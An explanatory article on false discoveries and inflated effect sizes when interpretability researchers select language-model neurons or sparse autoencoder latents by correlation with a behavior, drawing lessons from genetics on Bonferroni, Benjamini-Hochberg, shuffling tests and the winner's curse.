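# False discoveries and inflated effects when neurons are selected by correlation with a behavior

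## What is a neuron screen, and why compare it with the search for disease genes?

A neuron screen is a search through a neural network's internal variables for those whose activity correlates with some property of the text the network is processing. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of language models, use these screens to find variables related to properties such as sentiment or whether the model's answer is false. They run the model on hundreds or thousands of labelled prompts, record every variable's activity on each prompt, score each variable by how closely its activity follows the labels, and keep the highest-scoring variables.

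Screening neurons is risky because a large model has millions of them, and some will score well by chance even if none has anything to do with the label. Geneticists had the same problem when they looked for the DNA differences behind common diseases. Most of the many findings they published failed when other groups retested them. Geneticists then changed their methods and began to get findings that other groups could replicate.

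### Neurons and sparse autoencoder latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, which handles one token at a time. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes the usual feedforward block as an expansion followed by a contraction. A first matrix turns the token's vector x into a list typically about four times as long, a nonlinear function acts on every entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original length:

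h = σ(W₁x), y = W₂h

A neuron is one entry of h, and its activation is the value of that entry on a given token. Each neuron multiplies its own fixed vector (one column of W₂) by its activation and adds the result to the output y, so a neuron with zero activation adds nothing. The Gemma and Llama models discussed below instead compute h as the product of two expansions, but the neurons are still the entries of h.

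Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, and so spread the features over overlapping sets of neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the overlap. As Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, sets it out, an SAE consists of an encoder E, which turns a vector of activations x into a much longer list of numbers, and a decoder D, which rebuilds x from that list. Training minimises

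‖x − D(E(x))‖² + λ · ‖E(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in the long list, and it pushes most of them to zero. The result describes x as a sum of a few active directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, with its activation, is an SAE latent. A screen treats neurons and latents the same way, and "unit" refers to either.

### From prompts to scores

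A neuron has a separate activation on every token, but a screen needs one number per prompt. The researcher may take the value on the last token, the average over all tokens, or the maximum. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screen for neurons associated with hallucinated answers, used only the answer tokens and measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to the block's whole output. These choices can change the ranking. For example, a neuron's strong response to one name will barely raise its average over two hundred tokens.

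The result is a table with one row per prompt, one column per unit, and a column for the attribute, such as 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a correct one. The simplest score is the Pearson correlation between a unit's column and the attribute's, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Another is the difference of class means, which is the unit's average activation on prompts with the attribute minus its average on prompts without it. This difference is often divided by the standard deviation so that units on different scales can be compared. A third score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the unit's activation is higher on a randomly drawn prompt with the attribute than on a randomly drawn prompt without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means the unit separates the two groups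 perfectly.

Suppose a screen has 500 hallucinated and 500 correct answers, and one neuron's activation averages 0.30 on the hallucinated answers and 0.24 on the correct ones, with a standard deviation of 0.40 within each group. The means differ by 0.06, or 0.15 standard deviations. This weak association can also be expressed as a correlation of about 0.075 or, if the activations follow a bell curve, an AUROC of about 0.54.

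Sparse regression instead scores all the units together. The researcher fits a logistic regression that predicts the attribute from every unit, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, so that most weights end at exactly zero. The hits are the units with nonzero weights, or only those with positive weights. Gao and colleagues selected their neurons this way. A unit's weight depends on which other units are in the regression, and a unit with a high correlation can get a weight of zero because a similar unit received the weight instead.

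### How many units there are

A model's neuron count is its number of layers times the width of the feedforward block's hidden layer. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has a hidden-layer width of 10,240, according to the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page, and 34 layers, according to a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the corresponding figures for Meta's Llama 3 family.

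| Model | Layers | Hidden width | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 10,240 | 348,160 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 |

Gao and colleagues kept 0.10 per thousand of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B, which comes to about 35 out of 348,160.

SAEs add more units to test, since researchers often train one for each layer and each has its own dictionary. Enkhbayar examined one with 32,768 latents for a single layer of Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, so there were eight latents for every sentence. Screens commonly have far more units than examples, which makes an impressive score easy to get by chance.

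### What a test can tell about one unit

A null hypothesis is the assumption that there is nothing to find. For one neuron, it might be that the average activation is the same on hallucinated and correct answers. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for concept neurons in models of tabular data, states one for a whole screen: no neuron has a preferential association with any concept, and no concept with any neuron. The p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

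A p-value depends on how much a score varies by chance. The standard error measures this variation. It is the typical distance between an estimate from one sample of prompts and the value that an unlimited supply of prompts would give. For the neuron above, it is 0.40 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.025. The observed difference of 0.06 is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.018. This is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so the neuron counts as a hit.

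With 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000 and the same averages, the standard error falls to 0.008. The difference is now 7.5 standard errors from zero, and the p-value is below one in a trillion. But the gap is still 0.15 standard deviations, so the neuron is no better at telling hallucinated answers from correct ones. That gap is the effect size, which measures how strong the association is, while the p-value measures the evidence that it isn't zero. In a large screen, a neuron with a tiny p-value may therefore be useless as a detector.

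Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. If the true gap is 0.15 standard deviations, a test with 1,000 prompts has a power of about 66% at the 0.05 threshold. At the threshold genetics came to use, 5 in 100 million, the same test would detect the neuron only about once in a thousand attempts, so a threshold this strict needs a larger sample. With 10,000 prompts, the test would detect the neuron 98% of the time.

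### The candidate-gene years

A variant is a position in the genome at which people differ, such as where some carry the letter A and others G. Most of the genome comes in two copies, so a person usually has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given letter at a variant. This count corresponds to a neuron's activation in a neuron screen. Geneticists compare people with and without a disease, and usually express the effect size as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of the disease change with each copy of the letter. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

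When measuring genetic variants was expensive, researchers tested a few at a time, in "candidate" genes that they chose on biological grounds. The favourite candidate for depression was the serotonin transporter gene, because serotonin was central to theories of the illness. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for association with depression, and few groups agreed with each other.

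Genetic associations reported for other diseases were often unreliable too. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002) found over 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Of the 166 that researchers had studied three or more times, 6 replicated consistently. Well over half of the other 160 were found again at least once, but one successful repeat could not show whether an effect was weak but real or had appeared by chance twice. *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (2001), which pooled 370 studies of 36 associations, found that the first study of an association agreed only modestly with later ones.

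Once biobanks had collected DNA from hundreds of thousands of people, geneticists could run a much harder test. They took the eighteen genes studied most in the depression literature, registered their analysis plan in advance, and tested the genes in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that the most-studied variants affected depression, alone or in combination with childhood trauma and other stresses. As a set, the eighteen genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. One of them, DRD2, showed an association in one dataset but not in the other. The samples gave a better than 99.99% chance of detecting effects as large as those the candidate-gene studies had commonly reported, so low power cannot explain the result.

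The original studies were the ones that lacked statistical power. The strongest single variant in a large later study of depression had an odds ratio of 1.044. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power takes about 34,100 people, even at the lenient significance threshold of 0.05. In a review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 that looked for interactions between candidate genes and the environment, the median sample was 345 people.

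Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009), in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, attribute the failures to small samples, significance thresholds that ignored how unlikely any given variant was to matter, and groups measuring different variants. This last problem let false findings survive, because a second group would test several neighbouring variants, find one with p below 0.05, and announce a replication even though the original report was about a different variant.

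### The genome-wide reform

New technology then let geneticists measure hundreds of thousands of variants at once and search the whole genome without choosing candidates. Such a search is called a genome-wide association study (GWAS). It would have produced even more false discoveries under the old standards, but the field changed its standards along with the technology.

The argument for a stricter threshold starts from the odds that a hit is true:

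odds that a hit is true = prior odds × power ÷ threshold

*Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, a 2016 proposal on statistical practice, describes how the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium used this reasoning in an influential 2007 study. The consortium assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 that a given variant matters for a disease, and a power of 0.5. Under those assumptions, a threshold of 0.05 would give one true hit for every 10,000 false ones. The consortium wanted ten true hits for every false one, which required a threshold of 5 in 10 million. The study reported 21 associations at that threshold, and virtually all of them have since replicated. The prior odds are an assumption, and they may be much higher for neurons, since an attribute such as sentiment could be reflected in a large share of a model's units.

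The convention soon became ten times stricter. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension*, a 2010 review, credits the threshold of 5 in 100 million to Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas. It explains the threshold as 0.05 divided by a million independent tests, which keeps the probability of any false hit at about 5%. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) used real British genotypes and random reshuffling to measure how small p-values get by chance, and arrived at a similar threshold of 7.2 in 100 million.

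In 2007, a working group of the National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute also set criteria for replication, in *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association*. The group said a follow-up study should test the same variant, or a perfect stand-in for it, against a comparable trait in a comparable population, with enough people to detect the effect. It also asked journals to publish well-conducted studies that failed to replicate an association. By 2009, Kraft and colleagues report, many leading journals rejected associations without concrete evidence of replication.

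The new method yielded many associations for the same trait, depression. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) pooled data from 688,808 people with major depression and 4,364,225 without it, and the 697 associations lie at 635 places in the genome. The effects are small. Scores that add up the effects of many variants explain at most 5.8% of the variance in liability to depression among Europeans. Even a replicated association does not show that a variant is causal, since it may only lie near the causal one. The 2007 working group called replication the beginning of the search for the causal variant.

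### How the two searches correspond

Within interpretability research, Enkhbayar likens choosing among tens of thousands of latents to the problem that genomics faces. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" because they had not corrected for the number of places they tested. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Over 300 sentences from film reviews, a number of directions in the model's activations correlated with sentiment at p below 0.05, although the model had learned nothing. The paper points out that this is the easy case, because correcting for multiple tests removes these false correlations.

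Two more rows of the table below, ancestry and linkage disequilibrium, need explaining. Ancestry misleads geneticists when the people with a disease and the people without it come from different populations in different proportions. Any variant that is more common in one population will then appear to be correlated with the disease. In a screen, a prompt's topic or template can have the same effect. If most of the hallucinated answers are about obscure musicians, a neuron that responds to music will look like a hallucination neuron. Linkage disequilibrium is the correlation between nearby variants, which people tend to inherit together in blocks. Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues (2008) point out in *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error* that variants within such a block are not independent tests. The same is true of units that rise and fall together.

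| Genetics | Neuron screen | Role in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Unit | One of the many things that get a score |
| Trait, such as depression | Attribute, such as a hallucinated answer | The label that the score follows |
| Person | Prompt | One row of data; more rows give more power |
| Ancestry | Topic or template | A background difference that can produce a correlation by itself |
| Linkage disequilibrium | Correlated units | A reason why a harmless variant or unit can stand in for the one that matters |

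The comparison is imperfect, mainly because geneticists cannot edit the people they study and must recruit each one. A researcher studying a model can change a neuron while the model runs, see how the output changes, and generate new prompts at will. Separately trained models also have no shared numbering of neurons, so a hit in one model has no obvious counterpart to test in the next, whereas a genetic variant sits at the same position in everyone's genome.

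## How many neurons pass by chance, and how is the number of false hits controlled?

At a significance threshold of 0.05, one unrelated unit in twenty passes by chance. Screening a million units that have nothing to do with hallucination will return about 50,000 apparent hallucination neurons. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false hits, and there are two main ways to set it. Family-wise methods limit the probability of any false hit. False discovery rate (FDR) methods accept some false hits and limit their expected share of the selected units.

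### A screen of a million units

Suppose a researcher screens 1,000,000 units on 1,000 independent prompts. Of these units, 1,000 truly correlate with the attribute at r = 0.10, some positively and some negatively, and the other 999,000 do not correlate with it at all. The measured correlation of an unrelated unit has a standard error of about 1/√1000, or 0.032. Dividing a measured correlation by this standard error gives a z-score:

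z = r × √n

The z-scores of unrelated units follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those of the true units have the same spread, but their mean is 0.10 × √1000, or about 3.16, for positive correlations and about −3.16 for negative ones.

A p-value below 0.05 corresponds to a z-score more than 1.96 from zero. A true unit passes this threshold 88.5% of the time, so the researcher can expect about 885 true hits. Five percent of the 999,000 unrelated units also pass, which adds 49,950 false hits and makes about 98% of the list false.

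Keeping only the unit with the strongest correlation can also produce a false hit. If a million independent units are all unrelated to the attribute, there is a 50% chance that at least one shows a correlation stronger than 0.15, well above the 0.10 of the true units in this example.

### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction divides the error probability that the researcher will tolerate, α, by the number of tests, m. It keeps unit i if

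p(i) ≤ α/m

Each unrelated unit then passes with probability α/m. There are at most m unrelated units, so the probability that at least one passes is no more than m × α/m, which is α. This bound holds however the units are correlated with each other, because the probability that at least one passes can never exceed the sum of their individual probabilities.

With α = 0.05 and a million units, the threshold is 5 in 100 million, the same as in genetics, and a unit needs an absolute z-score above 5.45 to pass. The expected number of false hits falls from 49,950 to 0.05, but only about 11 of the 1,000 true units pass. A unit with a true correlation of 0.10 passes only if chance raises its measured correlation above 0.17, so the measured correlations of the units that pass also tend to be too high.

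### Benjamini-Hochberg

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed to control the share of false hits instead. If a list has R hits and V of them are false, the false share is V/R, or 0 if the list is empty. The FDR is the average of this share over many repetitions of the study. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) aims to keep it at or below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
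2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Keep the first k units.

If the researcher keeps every unit with a p-value up to t, about m × t unrelated units will pass by chance. If k units pass in total, the estimated share of false hits among them is m × t/k. BH selects the longest list that keeps this estimate at or below q.

Here is how it works with ten units and q = 0.10, where the four largest p-values (0.39, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.93) are left out of the table:

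| Rank k | p-value | kq/m | At or below kq/m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.220 | 0.06 | No |

The largest k that meets the condition is 5, so BH keeps the first five units, including the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit. Bonferroni at 0.05 would keep only the first.

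In the million-unit screen, BH at 10% sets the threshold at a z-score of about 4.37, or a p-value of about 1.2 in 100,000. This gives about 113 true hits and 12 false ones. The threshold depends on the data. If more units were truly correlated with the behavior, BH would allow a larger p-value and the list would be longer.

If the tests are independent, the FDR is at most π₀q, where π₀ is the share of units unrelated to the attribute. The same bound holds under a certain kind of positive dependence (Dobriban, 2026, *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*). Roughly, this means that when an unrelated unit has a low p-value, the other p-values tend to be low too.

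### Storey's q-value and Benjamini-Yekutieli

BH behaves as if every unit might be unrelated. If many are not, it is stricter than it needs to be. John Storey's method estimates π₀ from the large p-values, which come mostly from unrelated units:

π₀ ≈ (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × m)

With λ = 0.5, the researcher counts the p-values above 0.5, doubles the count and divides by m. The q-value of a unit is the smallest estimated FDR at which that unit would still be on the list:

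q-value of unit i = the minimum, over all t ≥ p(i), of π₀ × m × t / (number of p-values ≤ t)

Keeping every unit with a q-value up to 0.10 targets an FDR of 10%. This works in large screens if the units are independent or weakly dependent. Strong correlation between units can distort both the estimate of π₀ and the list of selected units. In the million-unit example, π₀ is 0.999, so Storey's method gives almost the same list as BH. The method would help more if 40% of units were related to the attribute being tested, such as sentiment. Then π₀ would be 0.6, and the researcher could in effect run BH at 17% for a true FDR of 10%.

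The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY), from 2001, works under any dependence. It replaces the limit kq/m with

kq / (m × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For a million units H is about 14.4, so BY at 10% amounts to running BH at 0.7%. That removes most of the advantage over Bonferroni, as the expected numbers for the example show:

| Rule | z-score needed | True hits | False hits |
|---|---|---|---|
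| p below 0.05 | 1.96 | 885 | 49,950 |
| BH at 10% | 4.37 | 113 | 12 |
| BY at 10% | 5.31 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 5.45 | 11 | 0.05 |

### When the units are correlated

Units in a language model are correlated with each other, and a screen usually looks for both positive and negative correlations with the behavior, so it needs two-sided tests. Under some correlations between units, BH can exceed its nominal FDR in two-sided tests, even on normally distributed data. Dobriban showed this in July 2026 with an example in which the FDR exceeds 0.0104 at a nominal level of 0.01, disproving what many statisticians had believed for about twenty years. GPT-5.6 Pro produced the proof, and Dobriban checked it.

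That excess is tiny, but others can be larger. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that the worst case is at least 0.063 at a nominal 0.05 and at least 0.121 at a nominal 0.10. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved an upper limit that holds for any number of tests, provided the scores of the unrelated units jointly follow a bell curve:

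FDR ≤ u × (1 + ln(1/u)), where u = 2.718 × π₀ × q

At q = 0.10 this limit is about 0.63, which is a weak guarantee. To use it to guarantee an FDR of at most 10%, a researcher must run BH at about 0.75%, which is barely less strict than BY. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) gives a different bound for tests whose correlations fade with the distance between them. This bound suits genetic variants, which correlate mostly with their neighbours, better than neurons in a layer, whose numbering is arbitrary.

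These worst cases need an unusual arrangement. In Dobriban's example, a common factor pushes the scores of the unrelated units and those of the true units in opposite directions. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, found that weak correlations of a more ordinary kind hardly change the average false share but make it vary more from study to study. When the typical (root-mean-square) correlation between tests is 0.1, the average moves by about 1% of its nominal value, but the standard deviation is about 60% of that value. In a simulation of 10,000 tests with q = 0.10, the standard deviation of the false share was about 1 percentage point without correlation and about 5 points with it.

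This happens because a study scores all its units against the same labels. If the labels happen to correlate with a broad pattern of activity, such as a response to long prompts, every unit that shares the pattern gets a high score. In another sample of prompts, the labels may not correlate with any such pattern, so hardly any units unrelated to the behavior score high.

This can badly distort the results of the million-unit screen. Suppose that in one study the z-scores of all units have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. More units pass, which loosens the BH threshold from 4.37 to 4.13, and the list has about 189 true hits and 174 false ones. Almost half the list is false, although the researcher ran BH at 10%. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the list has about 70 true hits and probably no false ones. A standard deviation of 1.1 is plausible. By Sun's formula, a typical correlation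 of 0.1 makes the variance of the unrelated z-scores differ from 1 by about 0.14 in an average study. A standard deviation of 1.1 corresponds to a variance of 1.21, a difference of 0.21.

The false share varies this much in real gene data too. Sun built 1,000 data sets by comparing random groups of five liver samples across 10,000 genes and adding known effects to a tenth of the genes. With BH at 10%, the false share averaged 8% across all the data sets, 1.5% in the best fifth and 27% in the worst fifth. In a well-known leukemia data set, BH at 10% selects 1,579 of 7,128 genes, and Sun estimates that 54% of the selected genes are false hits.

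Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, call this behavior bursty, meaning that most studies have few false hits but an occasional one has a great many. They found the burstiness severe only when many strong correlations extend across the whole set of tests. It may well be severe in language models, since units in different layers often respond to the same features of a prompt.

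### What an FDR of 10% does not mean

Because of these swings, an FDR of 10% limits the average false share over repeated studies, not the false share of any one list. Enkhbayar's study of sentiment latents selected 129 of 512 latents at an FDR of 10% using knockoffs, which are synthetic decoy copies of the latents. Enkhbayar mistakenly says researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The limit applies only to the average, and only if the method's assumptions hold, so the false share of this list could be lower or much higher.

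If no unit is related to the attribute, any hit is false, so the false share is either 0 or 100%. BH at 10% meets its guarantee by returning an empty list in at least nine studies out of ten, but in the remaining studies every hit is false.

The FDR is also an average over all the selected units, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular unit is a false discovery. In the million-unit example, where the list has an FDR of 10%, a unit that just passes BH, with a z-score of 4.37, has a 23% chance of being a false discovery. For a unit with a z-score of 5.45, the chance is about 1%.

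The FDR guarantee no longer holds if the researcher then filters the list by how interpretable the units look. Suppose 30 of the 125 hits have a clear description, such as "responds to names of musicians", and the paper presents only those. If 10 of the 12 false hits are among them, a third of the published units are false. Filtering could also lower the share of false hits, but the researcher can't tell which happened from the FDR of the full list. Bonferroni doesn't have this problem, because if the full list contains no false hits, neither does any selection from it.

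Filtering before the test is fine as long as the filter doesn't use the labels. Enkhbayar filtered this way and kept the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, which reduced the number of tests.

### What counts as a test

The number of tests, m, must include everything the researcher tried. If a researcher searches 34 layers and reports only the best one, the tests on all 34 count. So do tests that use the last token, the average or the maximum, and tests that replace the correlation with another score. If a paper leaves out the failed attempts, its correction is too weak and readers cannot tell.

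When a researcher tests several attributes, pooling their p-values can leave some attributes with only false hits. Suppose a researcher tests a million units against 50 attributes and runs BH at 10% on all 50 million p-values together. If sentiment alone contributes 10,000 true hits, BH will allow about 1,100 false hits in the pooled list, spread over all the attributes at about 22 each. An attribute with no true units then gets a list of about 22 units, all false, while the pooled FDR is still 10%.

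Huang, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies*, measured this effect in genetics by simulating searches for variants that change a nearby gene's activity. Of the 618 simulated genes, 200 had such a variant. These genes often had many significant variants each, because neighbouring variants are correlated, which lengthened the pooled list. With BH at 5% over all variant-gene pairs, more than 60% of the reported genes were false in some of the large samples.

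Correcting in two steps largely solved the problem. Huang and colleagues first corrected for the number of variants tested at each gene, then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure to each gene's smallest corrected p-value. False discoveries stayed near or below 5% of the genes reported, except where the study had little power. In a neuron screen, the same method would first test which attributes have any related unit, then list units only for those attributes.

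*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) selects SAE latents by running BH separately within each of eleven tasks instead of pooling them, so one task's hits cannot make another's threshold more lenient. But each separate run adds another chance of false hits. If eleven independent attributes had no related units and BH ran at 10% on each, the chance of at least one false hit would be up to 69%.

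### Shuffling the labels

A researcher can measure how high the scores get by chance, without a formula, by shuffling the column of labels and scoring every unit again. Shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the activations but keeps the correlations among units, because each prompt's row of activations stays intact. Geneticists do the same when they shuffle trait values among people and hold the genotypes fixed.

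To control the family-wise error rate, the researcher records the largest absolute score of any unit in each shuffle. After 1,000 shuffles, the 50th highest of these maxima becomes the threshold. Only about 5% of shuffles produce any score above it, so a unit in the real data whose absolute score exceeds it passes at a family-wise error rate of about 5%. If the researcher tried several layers, pooling methods and types of score, each shuffle must repeat the whole search, put the scores on a common scale, and record the largest.

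The p-value from B shuffles is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (B + 1)

As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles are just enough to get below 0.05 when the test uses the maximum. If the researcher instead computed a separate p-value for each unit and applied Bonferroni, reaching the threshold of 5 in 100 million would take about 20 million shuffles.

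The same shuffles give an estimate of the FDR. In the million-unit example, about 12 units pass a z-score of 4.37 in an average shuffle, compared with 125 in the real data, which suggests that about 10% of the hits are false. The count from each shuffle is also worth reporting, because if most shuffles give two or three hits and a few give 150, the average of 12 is a poor estimate of the number of false hits in one study.

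A permutation test must shuffle labels between whole prompts, so that all tokens from a prompt keep the same label. Suppose 100 tokens from each of 1,000 prompts are given their prompt's label and treated as 100,000 independent observations. If a unit's activations on two tokens of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, its z-scores come out too large by a factor of √(1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 4.6. Such a unit then has a 23% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold even if it is unrelated to the behavior. Shuffling the labels token by token would hide this error, because tokens from the same prompt would no longer share a label. Paraphrases of the same question that share a label should also be shuffled as a group.

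Shuffling does not protect against a confounder such as topic, since it breaks the link between label and topic along with everything else.

### The effective number of tests

Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when units are correlated, because their tests are not independent. The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would need the same p-value threshold as the correlated ones. It equals 0.05 divided by the threshold obtained from shuffling. For example, Dudbridge and Gusnanto's genome-wide threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to about 690,000 independent tests.

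Another approach uses the correlations between tests to estimate the effective number of independent tests. Huang and colleagues applied one such program, eigenMT, to the variants at each gene. Its false discovery rate was the closest to the intended 5%, but plain Bonferroni correction at the same step found about as many genes with true associations.

The gain is modest in the million-unit screen too. If the units came in groups of ten identical copies, the effective number would be 100,000, the required z-score would fall from 5.45 to 5.03, and about 31 true units would pass instead of 11. Estimating the effective number from the units' correlations is also risky when there are far more units than prompts. A correlation matrix computed from 1,000 prompts has at most 999 independent dimensions, so a simple count of them would make the threshold far too lenient, a problem that shuffling avoids.

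### Units that rarely fire

None of these corrections works if the p-values themselves are wrong. SAE latents that are active on only a few prompts are likely to produce wrong p-values, as rare variants do in genetics. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, even Bonferroni over all the tests failed to keep false genes at 5% when the causal variants had a frequency of 1% or less and the sample was below 1,000. When gene activity had a skewed distribution with extreme values and was not transformed, the FDR approached 100%, because an extreme value sometimes fell on one of the few people with a rare variant. A rarely active latent and a skewed attribute, such as answer length, could cause the same problem.

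Huang and colleagues recommend excluding variants with a frequency below 10% in samples of 100, below 5% in samples of 200 and below 1% in samples of 500. A similar minimum makes sense for latents. With 500 hallucinated and 500 correct answers, a latent must be active on at least 25 prompts, all with hallucinated answers or all with correct ones, for a shuffling test to give it a p-value as low as 5 in 100 million. Rarer latents cannot reach that threshold, so testing them only increases m.

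### Choosing between the two error rates

Family-wise control suits a short list of units that a researcher will name and act on. If a team plans to publish the indices of five hallucination neurons, or switch them off in a product, even one false hit is a real problem. FDR control suits a list of candidates for further tests, where a false hit wastes little work but a missed unit is left out of those tests.

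In the million-unit example, the researcher could test the 125 candidates from BH on 1,000 new prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for 125 tests. About 40 true units would pass, compared with 11 in a Bonferroni screen of the first 1,000 prompts alone. A single Bonferroni screen of all 2,000 prompts would find more, about 164 true units, but keeping the new prompts separate gives estimates of the candidates' correlations that the selection has not inflated.

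More prompts also change which method looks better. With 5,000 prompts, Bonferroni finds about 947 of the 1,000 true units, and the expected number of false hits is still 0.05. BH at 10% finds nearly all 1,000 but adds about 111 false ones, because it allows about a tenth of the list to be false however many prompts are used. A researcher who can label a few thousand more prompts may not need to accept BH's false hits.

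## How much do the strongest correlations shrink when they are measured again?

A unit that truly correlates with a behavior usually shows a stronger correlation in the screen that found it than in later measurements. Chance raises some measured correlations and lowers others, and the correlations that pass a threshold are mostly ones that chance has raised. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. In the million-unit example with 1,000 prompts, units with a true correlation of 0.10 have an average measured correlation of about 0.18 if they pass the Bonferroni threshold and about 0.15 if they pass Benjamini-Hochberg (BH).

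### The size of the bias

Let μ be the average of a unit's z-score over many samples of prompts. In any one sample, z follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the researcher keeps the unit if z is above c. (A unit with a positive correlation has almost no chance of passing on the negative side, so the calculation leaves that side out.) In the samples where the unit passes, its average z-score is

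E[z | z > c] = ∫ z φ(z − μ) dz / ∫ φ(z − μ) dz

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and both integrals run from c to infinity. Writing z as μ + t splits the top integral into two parts. One part is μ times the bottom integral. The other is the integral of t φ(t) from c − μ upward, which equals φ(c − μ) because the derivative of φ(t) is −t φ(t). The bottom integral is 1 − Φ(c − μ), where Φ(x) is the area under the curve below x. So

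E[z | z > c] = μ + φ(c − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ))

The last term is the bias, in standard errors, and its denominator is the power of the test. Bias and power both depend only on c − μ, so units with the same power have the same bias. The bias is 0.35 standard errors at 80% power, 0.8 at 50% and 2.7 at 1%.

In the example, μ is 3.16 and the Bonferroni threshold is 5.45, which gives a bias of 2.63 and an average z-score of 5.79. Dividing by √1000 turns this into a correlation of 0.183. The same calculation for other thresholds and sample sizes gives:

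| Prompts | Rule | True units found | Their average measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | p below 0.05 | 88.5% | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | BH at 10% | 11% | 0.154 |
| 1,000 | Bonferroni at 5% | 1% | 0.183 |
| 2,000 | Bonferroni at 5% | 16% | 0.134 |
| 5,000 | Bonferroni at 5% | 95% | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | Bonferroni at 5% | Nearly all | 0.100 |

With 10,000 prompts, the true units have an average z-score of 10. Almost all of them pass whether chance raised or lowered their scores, so the bias nearly vanishes.

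If a true unit passed Bonferroni with a correlation of 0.18, its correlation should fall to about 0.10 on new prompts, while a false hit's should fall to about zero, so a weaker correlation alone doesn't show that a unit was a false hit. Because of the winner's curse, a researcher who uses the original correlation to choose the size of the re-test will include too few prompts to tell the two apart reliably. About 230 new prompts would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.18 with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold. At the true value of 0.10, the same re-test has only 33% power, and reaching 80% would take about 785 prompts.

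### Stricter thresholds and FDR control

Every unit on the Bonferroni list has a measured correlation of at least 0.172, so their measured average must be higher than that, however weak the true correlations are. A stricter threshold raises this minimum and so increases the bias for a unit of a given true strength.

A stricter threshold can produce a less inflated list, because true effects vary in a real screen and a lenient threshold admits many weak or unrelated units whose scores are mostly luck. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, found this when they split genetic data on about 330,000 people into halves and compared the estimates. For body mass index, 34% of the variants that passed a p-value threshold of 5 in 10,000 in one half had estimates that were significantly too high, compared with 23% at a threshold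 of 5 in 100 million.

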